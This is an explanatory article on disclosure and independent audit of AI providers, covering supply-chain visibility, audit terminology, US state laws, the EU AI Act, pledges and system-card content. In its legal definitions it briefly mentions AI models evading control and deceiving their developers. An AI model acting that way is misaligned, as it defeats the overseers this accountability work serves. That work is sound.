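# Transparency and independent audit of AI providers

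## What it means to disclose, to audit and to be independent

Transparency and independent audit are two ways for outsiders to judge the companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). A transparent company tells others how it builds, tests and supervises its systems. In an independent audit, someone outside the company checks the evidence for those statements against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. Accountants, aviation inspectors and food-safety laboratories have long worked this way. In AI, the practice is new and its terms are not yet settled.

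Most organisations that use AI in their work did not build it. These organisations, called deployers, get it from a provider, which develops an AI model or system and supplies it to others. Deployers can rarely see how the provider made or tested the AI, and regulators and the public often see even less. In September 2026 the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* described a series of proposals for outside assessment of AI, including calls from industry, state laws, federal bills and executive action.

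### Who can see what

In a hypothetical supply chain, a frontier developer, meaning a provider that trains the most capable general-purpose models, sells a software firm access to a model. The firm uses it to build an assistant that reads insurance claims, compares them with the policy and drafts a decision. An insurance company licenses the assistant for its claims staff, and a policyholder with a flooded kitchen receives a letter with the decision. The developer and the software firm are both providers here, and the insurer is the deployer.

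| | Can see | Cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Training data, its own test results, known failures of the model | What the assistant does with the model; whether claims staff read the drafts |
| Software firm | Its instructions to the model, the databases it connected, its own tests | How the developer trained the model; test results the developer kept back |
| Insurer | Claims, drafts, final decisions, complaints | Weaknesses that the developer or the software firm already knows about |
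| Policyholder | The letter | Almost everything else, perhaps including the fact that a model drafted it |

No one in this chain knows everything about the system, as Reed, Austria and colleagues also conclude in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), a legal study of such chains. (They call the middle company the deployer and the insurer's counterpart the user.) They give three reasons why a risk can stay hidden from the organisation at the end: a supplier may know of it but keep quiet for commercial reasons, a supplier may not know that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when the parts are combined. For example, suppose the model is less accurate on the last pages of very long documents, the software firm's program puts policy exclusions last, and the insurer's oldest policies run to eighty pages. None of these facts would worry the company that knows it, but together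 they produce wrong decisions. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) describes the same limit in engineering terms, where each party can generally see and control only the components it manages.

People outside the chain are worse placed. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) lists seven things that developers and deployers have and a person seeking evidence lacks, including the model, the data, records of design decisions, logs of the system in use, and the computing power to analyse any of it. The paper treats logs as the main source on how a system behaves in practice, although arguments about access have mostly concerned the model and the data. A policyholder disputing a refused claim would probably learn more from the record of that claim than from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up.

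Policymakers also have limited information about how AI developers and deployers test for and monitor risks, and how well their precautions work, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts.

### Telling and checking

A disclosure is information that a provider gives about a system or its own practices, whether to the public, to customers, or in confidence to an authority or auditor. The best-known kind is the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, tests, limits and safeguards. Readers of a system card learn what the developer says it does, which is enough for many purposes. For example, a software firm may need to know how long a document the model accepts, and the developer has little reason to misstate the figure because the firm would find out within a day.

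Organisations also have to pass disclosures along the supply chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) describes how this works for a hiring system under EU law. The model's provider gives documentation to the software provider, which gives instructions to the employer, which must tell applicants what part the AI played and be able to explain the decision. Each organisation depends on what the previous one passed on, so an omission by the model's provider can leave the employer unable to answer an applicant's question.

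Disclosure is less useful when the reader cannot check it and the company gains from a flattering account. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that public information rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad findings. A customer with those worries needs an auditor, whose job is to examine the underlying evidence.

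The auditor in turn needs something to test. Brundage and colleagues observe that if a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system", confirming the claim achieves little. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, holds that transparency is valuable mainly insofar as it contributes to accountability, and that critical evaluation is one way to get from transparency to accountability.

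A developer that published a two-hundred-page system card but deleted the records behind it could not be audited well. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes transparency, the availability of information about a system, from auditability, the capacity of a system to undergo systematic and independent assessment. Auditability depends on documents, traceable data and access to logs, so a developer that publishes little could still be audited well if it kept complete test records.

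### Guard rails of two kinds

Technical guard rails are part of an AI system or run alongside it. Developers remove harmful material from training data, train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and use software to monitor for misuse. Non-technical guard rails are duties, records, outside checks and contracts. They make particular people responsible for keeping the technical measures working and leave evidence of whether those people did so, but none of them stops a harmful answer by itself.

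For example, a developer may say that its filter screens out requests for help with malicious software. A contract obliges the developer to run the filter for every customer, and a log records who changed its settings and when. An internal control, meaning a routine inside the company that should prevent, detect or correct a failure, requires a second engineer to approve each change. An auditor can compare the contract with the log, look for customers or dates without the filter, ask for the approvals behind a sample of changes, and then send test requests to find out what gets through. Sending test requests is an ordinary technical test, which on its own would show only whether the filter worked at the time.

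Disclosure and audit both matter because technical safeguards sometimes fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates content filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse but vulnerable to some attacks. It also finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards.

Human review falls between the two kinds, and *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) classes it as sociotechnical. The invented insurer might require a member of staff to approve every refusal. Reed and colleagues warn that people in this position may come to rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. Timestamps would help to show whether this is happening. If staff approve refusals four seconds after opening the file, the insurer has the safeguard but it does not work.

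### First, second and third parties

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It classifies checks by the checker's relation to what is being checked.

- **First-party:** the organisation that provides the thing checks it. The developer's own testers do first-party work, and so does an outside consultant who acts for the developer and under its control.
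- **Second-party:** someone with an interest in using the thing checks it. The software firm might examine the developer, or the insurer the software firm, and a specialist hired for the purpose counts as second-party too.
- **Third-party:** the checker is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. ANSI, the American standards institute, gives certification bodies and regulators as typical examples, although ISO/IEC places regulators who protect consumers under second-party.

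AI researchers often use "second-party" and "third-party" differently from ISO. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) counts any auditor under contract to the developer as second-party, including the big accountancy firms, and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no such contract. The same paid audit can therefore be third-party under the ISO definitions but second-party in a research paper. Raji, Xu and colleagues, in *Outsider Oversight* (2022), acknowledge that usage is inconsistent and recommend looking at the actual arrangement rather than the label. The ISO meanings seem safer for drafting a contract because they depend on who controls the auditor and who wants to use the product, rather than on whether the auditor has a contract, as most do with somebody.

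ISO/IEC also separates independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control or authority, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the result. An audit firm that is independent of the developer may still be lenient because it hopes to be hired again, and an employee on the developer's internal audit team may be impartial but is not independent, because they answer to the same chief executive as the people they audit. In *Assessing AI* (2025), Bogen treats independence as a matter of degree and suggests asking who chose the systems and questions to examine, who decides what to publish, and whether the assessor wants a long relationship with the company. She gives the example of METR, a research organisation that has tested models together with leading developers and has cautioned against treating that work as meaningful oversight.

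### One claim, four kinds of check

Suppose a developer publishes the sentence "we test every release for dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. This is an attestation, a statement that something meets stated requirements, and it is supposed to rest on a review of the evidence. ISO/IEC calls an attestation a declaration when it comes from the company itself.

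An evaluation is a test of what a model or system does. For example, testers might ask one version of a model several hundred biology questions and score the answers. They would learn how that version handled those questions, but they could not conclude that every version would do the same or that it would handle every question that way.

An audit would check the whole sentence. The ISO definition that ANSI quotes requires a "systematic, independent and documented process" for getting evidence and judging it against criteria, and ISO/IEC's vocabulary adds that the criteria must be set first. So the auditor would begin by settling what counts as a test and what counts as a release, including whether an unannounced update or a model that only employees use is a release. The auditor would then match the list of every version in service over the past year against the test reports, compare the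 dates, and trace some of the results to the person who approved the launch. The report might say that the developer tested eleven of fourteen versions before release and two afterwards, and has no record of testing the remaining one. The conclusion's assurance level, meaning how much confidence it can support, depends on the access the auditor had and the checks they made.

The claim is in the present tense, so it covers future releases as well as past ones. ISO/IEC distinguishes verification, which can confirm statements about what has already happened, from validation, which can confirm only that a statement about intended future use is plausible. An auditor can verify the claim for the fourteen past releases, but can at most find it plausible for the fifteenth.

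Certification is attestation by a third party. A certifier might state that the developer's testing procedure meets a named standard. A customer would then know that the procedure met the standard and what the certification covers, but wouldn't see the detail about the fourteen versions. Such a statement does not by itself create a legal guarantee. Accreditation is a similar attestation that the certifier is competent and impartial.

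In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Bogen finds people using "audit", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to cover the study of organisations as well as models. Someone who receives an "audit report" should therefore find out what its writers examined and what criteria they used.

Even if an audit confirmed the developer's claim, the insurer could not be sure that it held for the assistant. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that OpenAI, in its May 2026 guidance on outside evaluations, noted that a model's abilities depend on the tools, memory and budget it is given. The software firm supplies these for the assistant, and the developer may not have tested the model with them.

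### The case for auditing, and the main doubt

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case for independent audit, though several of them work for organisations that assess AI companies and so have a stake in the matter. They argue that publication alone cannot earn well-founded trust, because many details of safety and security are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of chemical and biological threats in case it helps an attacker. Other industries handle this by letting independent auditors read the sensitive material and publish their conclusions. If AI developers did the same, the invented insurer, which employs no AI researchers, and every other customer could rely on one expert examination.

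Their other argument is that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". The people who judge whether a model is safe work for a company that wants to release it soon, and a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts. From other industries, they cite Boeing's 737 MAX, which they read as a case of excessive self-certification under commercial pressure. They also cite Enron, but that example supports a different lesson, because Enron had outside auditors and the weakness was auditors' dependence on a few large clients. The more direct evidence comes from AI, where government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then addressed.

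The doubters mostly accept that outside scrutiny is desirable, but they worry that nobody yet knows how to do it consistently. When NTIA asked for comments, respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria. Some feared "audit-washing", in which a company passes an audit with weak criteria and presents the result as proof of safety. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, said that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that assessors designed their studies inconsistently because they lacked technical standards. Its members are the companies that would be audited, but Verma and colleagues, who are academics, also find that AI lacks the established tools, metrics and expertise of financial or healthcare auditing.

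Few people can examine the most capable AI systems, and they lack an agreed standard to use, even though there are many assurance firms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, a category that covers far more than frontier models.

That doubt matters more for some questions than for others. NTIA thought audits should at least be able to check a company's claims about performance and limitations, and its governance controls. An auditor could check the invented developer's sentence about testing every release without an international standard, using a clear definition of "release", a list of versions and a set of dated test reports. It is much harder to judge whether the tests are good enough to catch a dangerous model, and because criteria are missing, the auditor has little to rely on beyond professional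 judgement.

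## Which laws and pledges require disclosure or an audit

Illinois is the only American state that requires developers of the most capable AI models to undergo an independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028. California requires those developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, and New York will from 2027, but neither state requires them to have their disclosures independently checked. The European Union (EU) requires checks before certain AI systems go on sale, but providers often do these checks themselves. Most of the other measures are studies, bills and voluntary pledges.

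### Working out which duties apply

A provider can work out which disclosure and audit requirements apply to it from the size of its model, its revenue, what customers use the system for, where it offers the system, and the date.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which passed as SB 315, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model is a frontier developer, but only "large" frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. California's law also uses computing power to determine which models it covers and places more requirements on companies with revenue above $500 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Newsom Signs First-in-US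 AI Safety Report Rules* (2025).

For example, suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $300 million in 2027. In Illinois, it must publish a short report with each new model and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need an auditor. If it earns $600 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029. It must have a published framework from that date, and the audit requirement begins 90 days later, at the start of April.

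These laws deal with catastrophic risk, which Illinois defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A wrongly refused insurance claim for a flooded kitchen is far outside that definition. The frontier laws also place no duty on the software firm or the insurer in the invented supply chain, because neither trains a frontier model. Laws based on how AI is used, such as New York City's hiring law and parts of the EU's rules, can apply to companies like these.

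A large developer can rarely avoid the American state laws by being based elsewhere. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, while California and Illinois set no minimum level of local activity. Illinois also bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, which names the company, its main owners and its contacts.

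Law firms disagree about when the Illinois Act starts. Cooley gives 1 January 2028, while DLA Piper gives 1 January 2027, with audits a year later. Most of the difference arises because the Act requires the disclosure statement from 2027 but the framework and audit from 2028. The Act sets no separate start date for the report that accompanies each new model or for the duty to report incidents, so a cautious developer would be ready to meet both requirements by January 2027.

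### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Act on 6 July 2026. Its central document is the frontier AI framework, a developer's written protocols for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act that requires this framework. That section also covers reports on new models, regular summaries of risk from the developer's internal use of its models, misleading statements, and redactions.

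Cooley describes the audit as covering the whole Act, but incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections. An auditor would still examine incident handling indirectly, because the developer must follow its framework, and the framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents.

The developer therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit. The Illinois General Assembly listed the subjects that a framework must address, but set no limit on how dangerous a model may be. If the invented developer's framework promises to test every release for biological-weapons capability and to hold back any model that scores above a threshold, the auditor can check that the tests took place and that the launch decisions followed the scores. If the threshold is too lenient, the Act provides no stricter one for the auditor to apply. A vague framework would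 leave even less to test. However, the auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail. DLA Piper observes that the Act doesn't define "internal controls", so a demanding auditor could probably examine much more than the developer's documents.

The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier-model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The state does not license or approve the auditor, and the Act does not stop the auditor's staff from later taking jobs with the developer.

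The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. The developer may set security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read materials on the premises, limiting note-taking and banning the removal of copies. These rules are reasonable for material about weapons or security weaknesses, but an auditor who keeps no copies will find it harder to defend a disputed finding a year later.

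The auditor's report must contain seven things:

- whether the developer has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and any recommendations;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including which senior people are responsible and what authority they have;
- a list of the people who worked on the audit;
- the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have;
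- the method of the audit and the nature of the information reviewed;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

Auditors may disagree about what "substantially" means. In the hypothetical audit described earlier, the developer failed to test three of fourteen versions before release. One auditor might call that substantial compliance with a promise to test every release, and another might not. Either auditor should describe the three exceptions under the second item if they consider them material.

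Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website. It must also send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management and homeland security agency. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. A developer must "annually retain" an auditor from 2028, so a developer that signs a contract in December 2028 might not publish its first report until well into 2029. An audit early in 2028 would have almost no period of compliance to examine, because the framework duty starts on the same day as the audit duty.

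Only the Attorney General can sue for the main penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. They apply to large frontier developers that skip the audit, fail to publish a required document or report an incident, mislead the public about catastrophic risk, or violate their own framework. The emergency management agency can separately charge $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement. Individuals cannot sue under the Act.

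A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. The fine would probably matter less than the published finding. Cooley warns developers that audit findings may also become evidence in investigations and lawsuits, where the sums could be larger.

### What redaction costs

DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted audit report. The Attorney General and the agency may ask for access, but the developer can give them a version redacted as necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the full report while it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward.

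In the example of the fourteen versions, the developer might publish the conclusion that it had substantially complied but black out the number and names of the versions, arguing that these details of unannounced models would reveal its commercial plans. Officials would learn that some tests were missing, but not whether it was three out of fourteen or three out of three hundred. The Attorney General would have to decide whether to sue without the most useful page of the report. A lawsuit might force the developer to disclose that page, but the Attorney General would need grounds to file one.

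Sending the full audit report to the state through the confidential channel that the Act creates for risk summaries would have given the Attorney General much better evidence and added little risk. Large developers must send the agency summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. Only officials with a specific need may read the summaries, and the public cannot obtain them through freedom-of-information requests. The legislators also exempted unredacted audit reports from such requests, in case the state came to hold any. The argument against sending full reports is that they may describe a security weakness or a dangerous capability, and every extra copy could be stolen, but legislators accepted that risk for the summaries.

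The Act contains a partial remedy. The auditor examines the section that contains the redaction rules and may read the originals, so next year's auditor could find that last year's redactions were unnecessary. But that finding would come a year late, and the developer would again redact the report before anyone else saw it.

### Disclosure without an audit in California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom approved it on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework and reports on their models. The law also creates a channel for companies and the public to report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, protects whistleblowers, and sets a civil penalty that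 the Attorney General enforces (Office of the Governor of California, 2025).

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is very similar to California's law. According to Cooley, it also requires large developers to register, name contacts and help pay for the law's administration. DLA Piper finds that New York omits California's whistleblower protections but allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California's maximum stays at $1 million. Where the two laws differed, Illinois legislators generally chose the stronger version, and they then added an audit requirement.

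One state's disclosure law can help customers in every other state, because anyone can read the published documents. The hypothetical insurer could be in Ohio and still read the framework that its supplier's supplier published to comply with California's law. That framework would be the developer's own account, without an outside auditor's conclusion.

### California's rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors, as reported in StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 sets up a way for the state to recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405 creates a register of all of them. Neither law requires any company to undergo an audit.

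Under the final text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026), the state's Government Operations Agency will designate auditors with proven expertise as independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the agency must set the application requirements, the criteria, and the procedures for suspending or removing an organisation. It must at least consider whether applicants can assess the risks of an AI system, have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the audited company's control. Designated organisations will report each year to the agency and the Legislature on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding and governance, but they need not report what their audits found.

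Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the framework voluntary, so developers need a reason to use it. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's drafts, shows that an early version gave them a strong one. If someone sued over injury or property damage, a developer whose model held a certificate would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The injured person would have had to overcome that presumption even if the certifier had been lenient. The enacted law makes an audit to a recognised standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is fairer to injured people but gives developers less reason to pay for an audit.

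AB 1405 is stricter about who may conduct audits. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law, so it isn't limited to frontier models. If the invented insurer operated in California and hired a specialist to check whether its claims assistant's controls met state law, the specialist would probably have to register.

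*AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires the auditor to give the audited company a signed report covering the audit's scope and results, remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its own safety rules. The auditor must also describe what it did not assess and any material gaps in its evidence or access. Illinois has no such express requirement. But AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report, so outsiders may never see it.

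Registered auditors must keep their supporting records for at least ten years and follow independence rules, including a ban on auditing their own work. Licensed accountants can satisfy the report and independence rules by following their profession's standards. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the register after giving notice and a chance to respond, and refer the case to the Attorney General. For accountants, the state's accountancy board investigates.

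The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two laws as creating a state licensing process. That description fits SB 813 better than the register, because under SB 813 the agency will judge competence before it designates anyone. The register mainly publishes what auditors say about themselves, with a notice that the state does not endorse them, so a registration number does not show a buyer that an auditor is accredited.

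Illinois developers must start hiring auditors on the day California's criteria are due, and a year before its register opens. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to choose their own methods, with little official guidance on how to audit a frontier developer competently.

### Proposals that would go further

Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license verification organisations. The Transparency Coalition identifies the measure as HB 797 and says it directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation. The coalition expects a licensing bill in early 2027. DLA Piper cites SB 384, which it says directs officials to evaluate the feasibility and effects of a licensing system. The two may be House and Senate versions of one measure, which are common in Virginia. Neither source describes a duty for AI companies.

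In Congress, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) proposes a national system. Large frontier developers would publish a framework within a year of enactment and hire federally licensed verification organisations. Continuing violations of the transparency rules would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day, so a month's delay could cost $30 million. Developers would have 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours in Illinois.

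The draft would also require the auditor to judge whether the developer's framework and precautions were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An Illinois auditor can report that a developer followed a lenient threshold, but a federal auditor would also have to decide whether the threshold was good enough. That judgment would be more useful to customers and the public, but much harder to make consistently, because auditors would have to weigh, say, faster drug research against a small chance of mass death, and no agreed method exists for doing so. The draft would let the Commerce Department write rules on methods and thresholds, and the audits would depend heavily on those rules.

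For three years after enactment, the draft would also override state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). If Congress passed it in 2027, it could override the Illinois audit requirement before the first reports appeared, depending on how courts read "model development". Newsweek reported in December 2026 that nobody had formally introduced the draft.

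California may act sooner. On 7 December 2026 a member of the state Assembly introduced AB 1, which is co-sponsored by two advocacy groups, Secure AI Project and Encode AI (Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). The bill would add an audit duty to the state's new rules for auditors. It would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko (2026) in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

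### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates many systems by their use. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, a provider must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, which include technical documentation and risk management.

For most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system (a first-party check, in ISO terms) and signs a declaration. A notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state, is required mainly in two situations. Providers of biometric systems need one unless they have fully applied recognised European standards, in which case they may assess themselves. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, is assessed under the law for that product, which often requires a notified body.

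The invented assistant handles home insurance claims, a use that is probably not on the high-risk list. If the software firm adapted it to price health insurance, that use would be on the list, but the firm could still assess the system itself. A customer who sees an EU declaration of conformity should therefore ask who did the assessment.

The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed these duties. They now apply to systems on the list of high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

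The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, whose signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test such models. These evaluators do not audit the company. Signatories may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do the work.

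Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than Illinois can impose for a single violation.

### Voluntary pledges

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has six signatories and sets out four layers of control. It is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking it. The federal government also has a confidential framework for testing models, which may inform officials but gives customers little to rely on.

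On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, without deadlines or common limits on risk. A breach of the testing promise would be hard for an auditor to find because "where appropriate" is so vague.

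A pledge can still have legal consequences. Illinois forbids frontier developers to make materially misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that publicly claimed to follow a pledge while ignoring it could face a penalty for that claim, and the case would be easier to prove the more specific the pledge was.

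### Duties, dates and enforcement

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duty | From | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers; fuller duties above $500 million revenue | Disclosure and incident reports | 1 January 2026 | State Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Disclosure, incident reports and registration | 1 January 2027 | State Attorney General |
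| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers; framework and audit only above $500 million revenue | Disclosure, incident reports and annual audit | Disclosure statement 2027; framework and audit 2028 | State Attorney General; emergency management agency for disclosure statements |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who seek designation | Meet the state's criteria and report annually | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
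| California AB 1405 | Anyone conducting a covered AI audit | Register; follow report and independence rules | 1 January 2029 | Government Operations Agency; accountancy board for accountants |
| Virginia study | State officials | Study licensing of verifiers | Under way | No duty on companies |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, according to use | Conformity assessment, sometimes by a notified body | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | National authorities |
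| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model providers; extra duties for systemic risk | Documentation and risk management; outside evaluation under the voluntary code | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | European Commission |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier developers; audit for large ones | Disclosure; audit of compliance and adequacy | Draft only | US and participating state attorneys general |
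| California ASSURE Act | Major AI companies | Outside safety auditors | Bill only | Not yet law |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Four layers of control | 29 September 2026 | Nobody |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate"; shared incident alerts | 9 November 2026 | Nobody |

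## What a provider should disclose, and to whom

A provider's disclosure should cover ten subjects: the system's identity and version, its intended and prohibited uses, its training data, the provider's tests, known failures, safeguards, human oversight, data handling, incidents, and changes since the last version. No single document required by US states or the EU covers all ten. Few readers need every detail, and some details should go only to regulators and auditors.

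### Model cards and system cards

In January 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, presented a paper proposing the model card, a short document to accompany each trained model. It would give the model's intended uses and separate test results for different groups of people and conditions of use. *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI* (Krook, Winter and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the nutrition label on food. Many developers never adopted the idea. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a study of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that found cards for only 44.2% of the models there.

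System cards came a few years later. Meta published one in 2022 for the software that ranks posts on Instagram, and OpenAI published one with GPT-4 in 2023. A model card is meant to describe the trained model alone, and a system card the whole product, including the instructions, databases and filters around the model. But the name of a document doesn't reliably show what it covers, because companies that make both the model and the product often publish one document for both, as Smith and Luka (2026) note in *Transparency in Generative AI Systems*, a guide for managers from the University of California, Berkeley.

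The difference matters more when two companies are involved. In the invented supply chain, the developer should document the model and the software firm should document the claims assistant. If the firm only forwarded the developer's card, the insurer might get detailed information about biology and coding tests but none about handling insurance claims.

### Useful and empty entries

| Entry | What a useful entry gives | What an empty one looks like |
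|---|---|---|
| Identity and version | Exact version of the system and of each model inside it, release date, contact | "Powered by industry-leading AI" |
| Intended and barred uses | Tasks, users, languages and limits; plausible uses that the provider has ruled out | "Suitable for many business needs" |
| Training data | Sources, period, languages, known gaps, any use of customer data | "A diverse mix of high-quality data" |
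| Test methods and results | Version tested, number and origin of cases, definition of an error, results by type of case | "95% accurate" |
| Known failures | Conditions, frequency, consequences, what the user can do | "AI can make mistakes" |
| Safeguards | What each one blocks, how often it failed in tests, who can switch it off | "Robust, multi-layered protection" |
| Human oversight | Who reviews which outputs, what they see, how long it takes, whether they can overrule the system | "A human is always in the loop" |
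| Data handling | What the provider keeps, where and for how long, who can read it, whether anyone trains on it | "We take privacy seriously" |
| Incidents | Date, effect, number of people affected, cause, remedy | "No significant incidents" |
| Changes | What changed, which tests the provider repeated, which results got worse | "Improved performance" |

The version comes first because every later entry applies to one version only. If the developer replaces the model but keeps its name, the software firm's old test results may no longer apply. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which EU providers can use to record facts about a general-purpose model, has fields for the model's unique identifier and any earlier models it was made from.

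A provider should list barred uses that a customer might try. "Do not use for injury claims" would help the insurer more than "do not use for illegal purposes". The Commission's form lets a provider describe either intended or restricted uses, so a provider can fill in that field without naming any restricted use.

Test results need the most explanation. If 95 of every 100 test claims were valid, an assistant that recommended paying every claim would be "95% accurate" without ever finding an exclusion. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a list of possible practices rather than rules, suggests that developers also disclose the time and resources spent on an evaluation, the evaluators' expertise, independence and access, and the evaluation's expected limitations. Readers should also know whether the model was trained on the test cases, since that may raise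 its score.

An entry on human oversight should include a realistic estimate of how long each check takes. If the software firm says that checking a refusal takes about six minutes, the insurer can use its own timestamps to identify staff who approve refusals in four seconds.

A report of "no significant incidents" means little unless the provider defines the term. The Illinois General Assembly limited "critical safety incidents" to events such as a loss of control that causes injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises that risk. Under that definition, a developer that had exposed thousands of customers' claim files could truthfully report no critical safety incidents.

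### Sorting the entries by reader

| Reader | What they have to decide | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Whether to trust the system or challenge a decision | Identity, uses, a way to complain; summaries of data, tests, safeguards and incidents |
| Customers building on the model | Whether the model suits their product and what to test themselves | Exact version, results by task, known failures, input limits, filter settings, notice of changes |
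| Deployers | When staff may rely on the output | Barred uses, failures in their kind of work, oversight instructions, data handling, incidents that affected them |
| Regulators | Whether the provider obeys the law | Full test results, training details, incident reports, internal risk assessments |
| Auditors | Whether the provider's statements are true | All of the above without redactions, and the records behind them |

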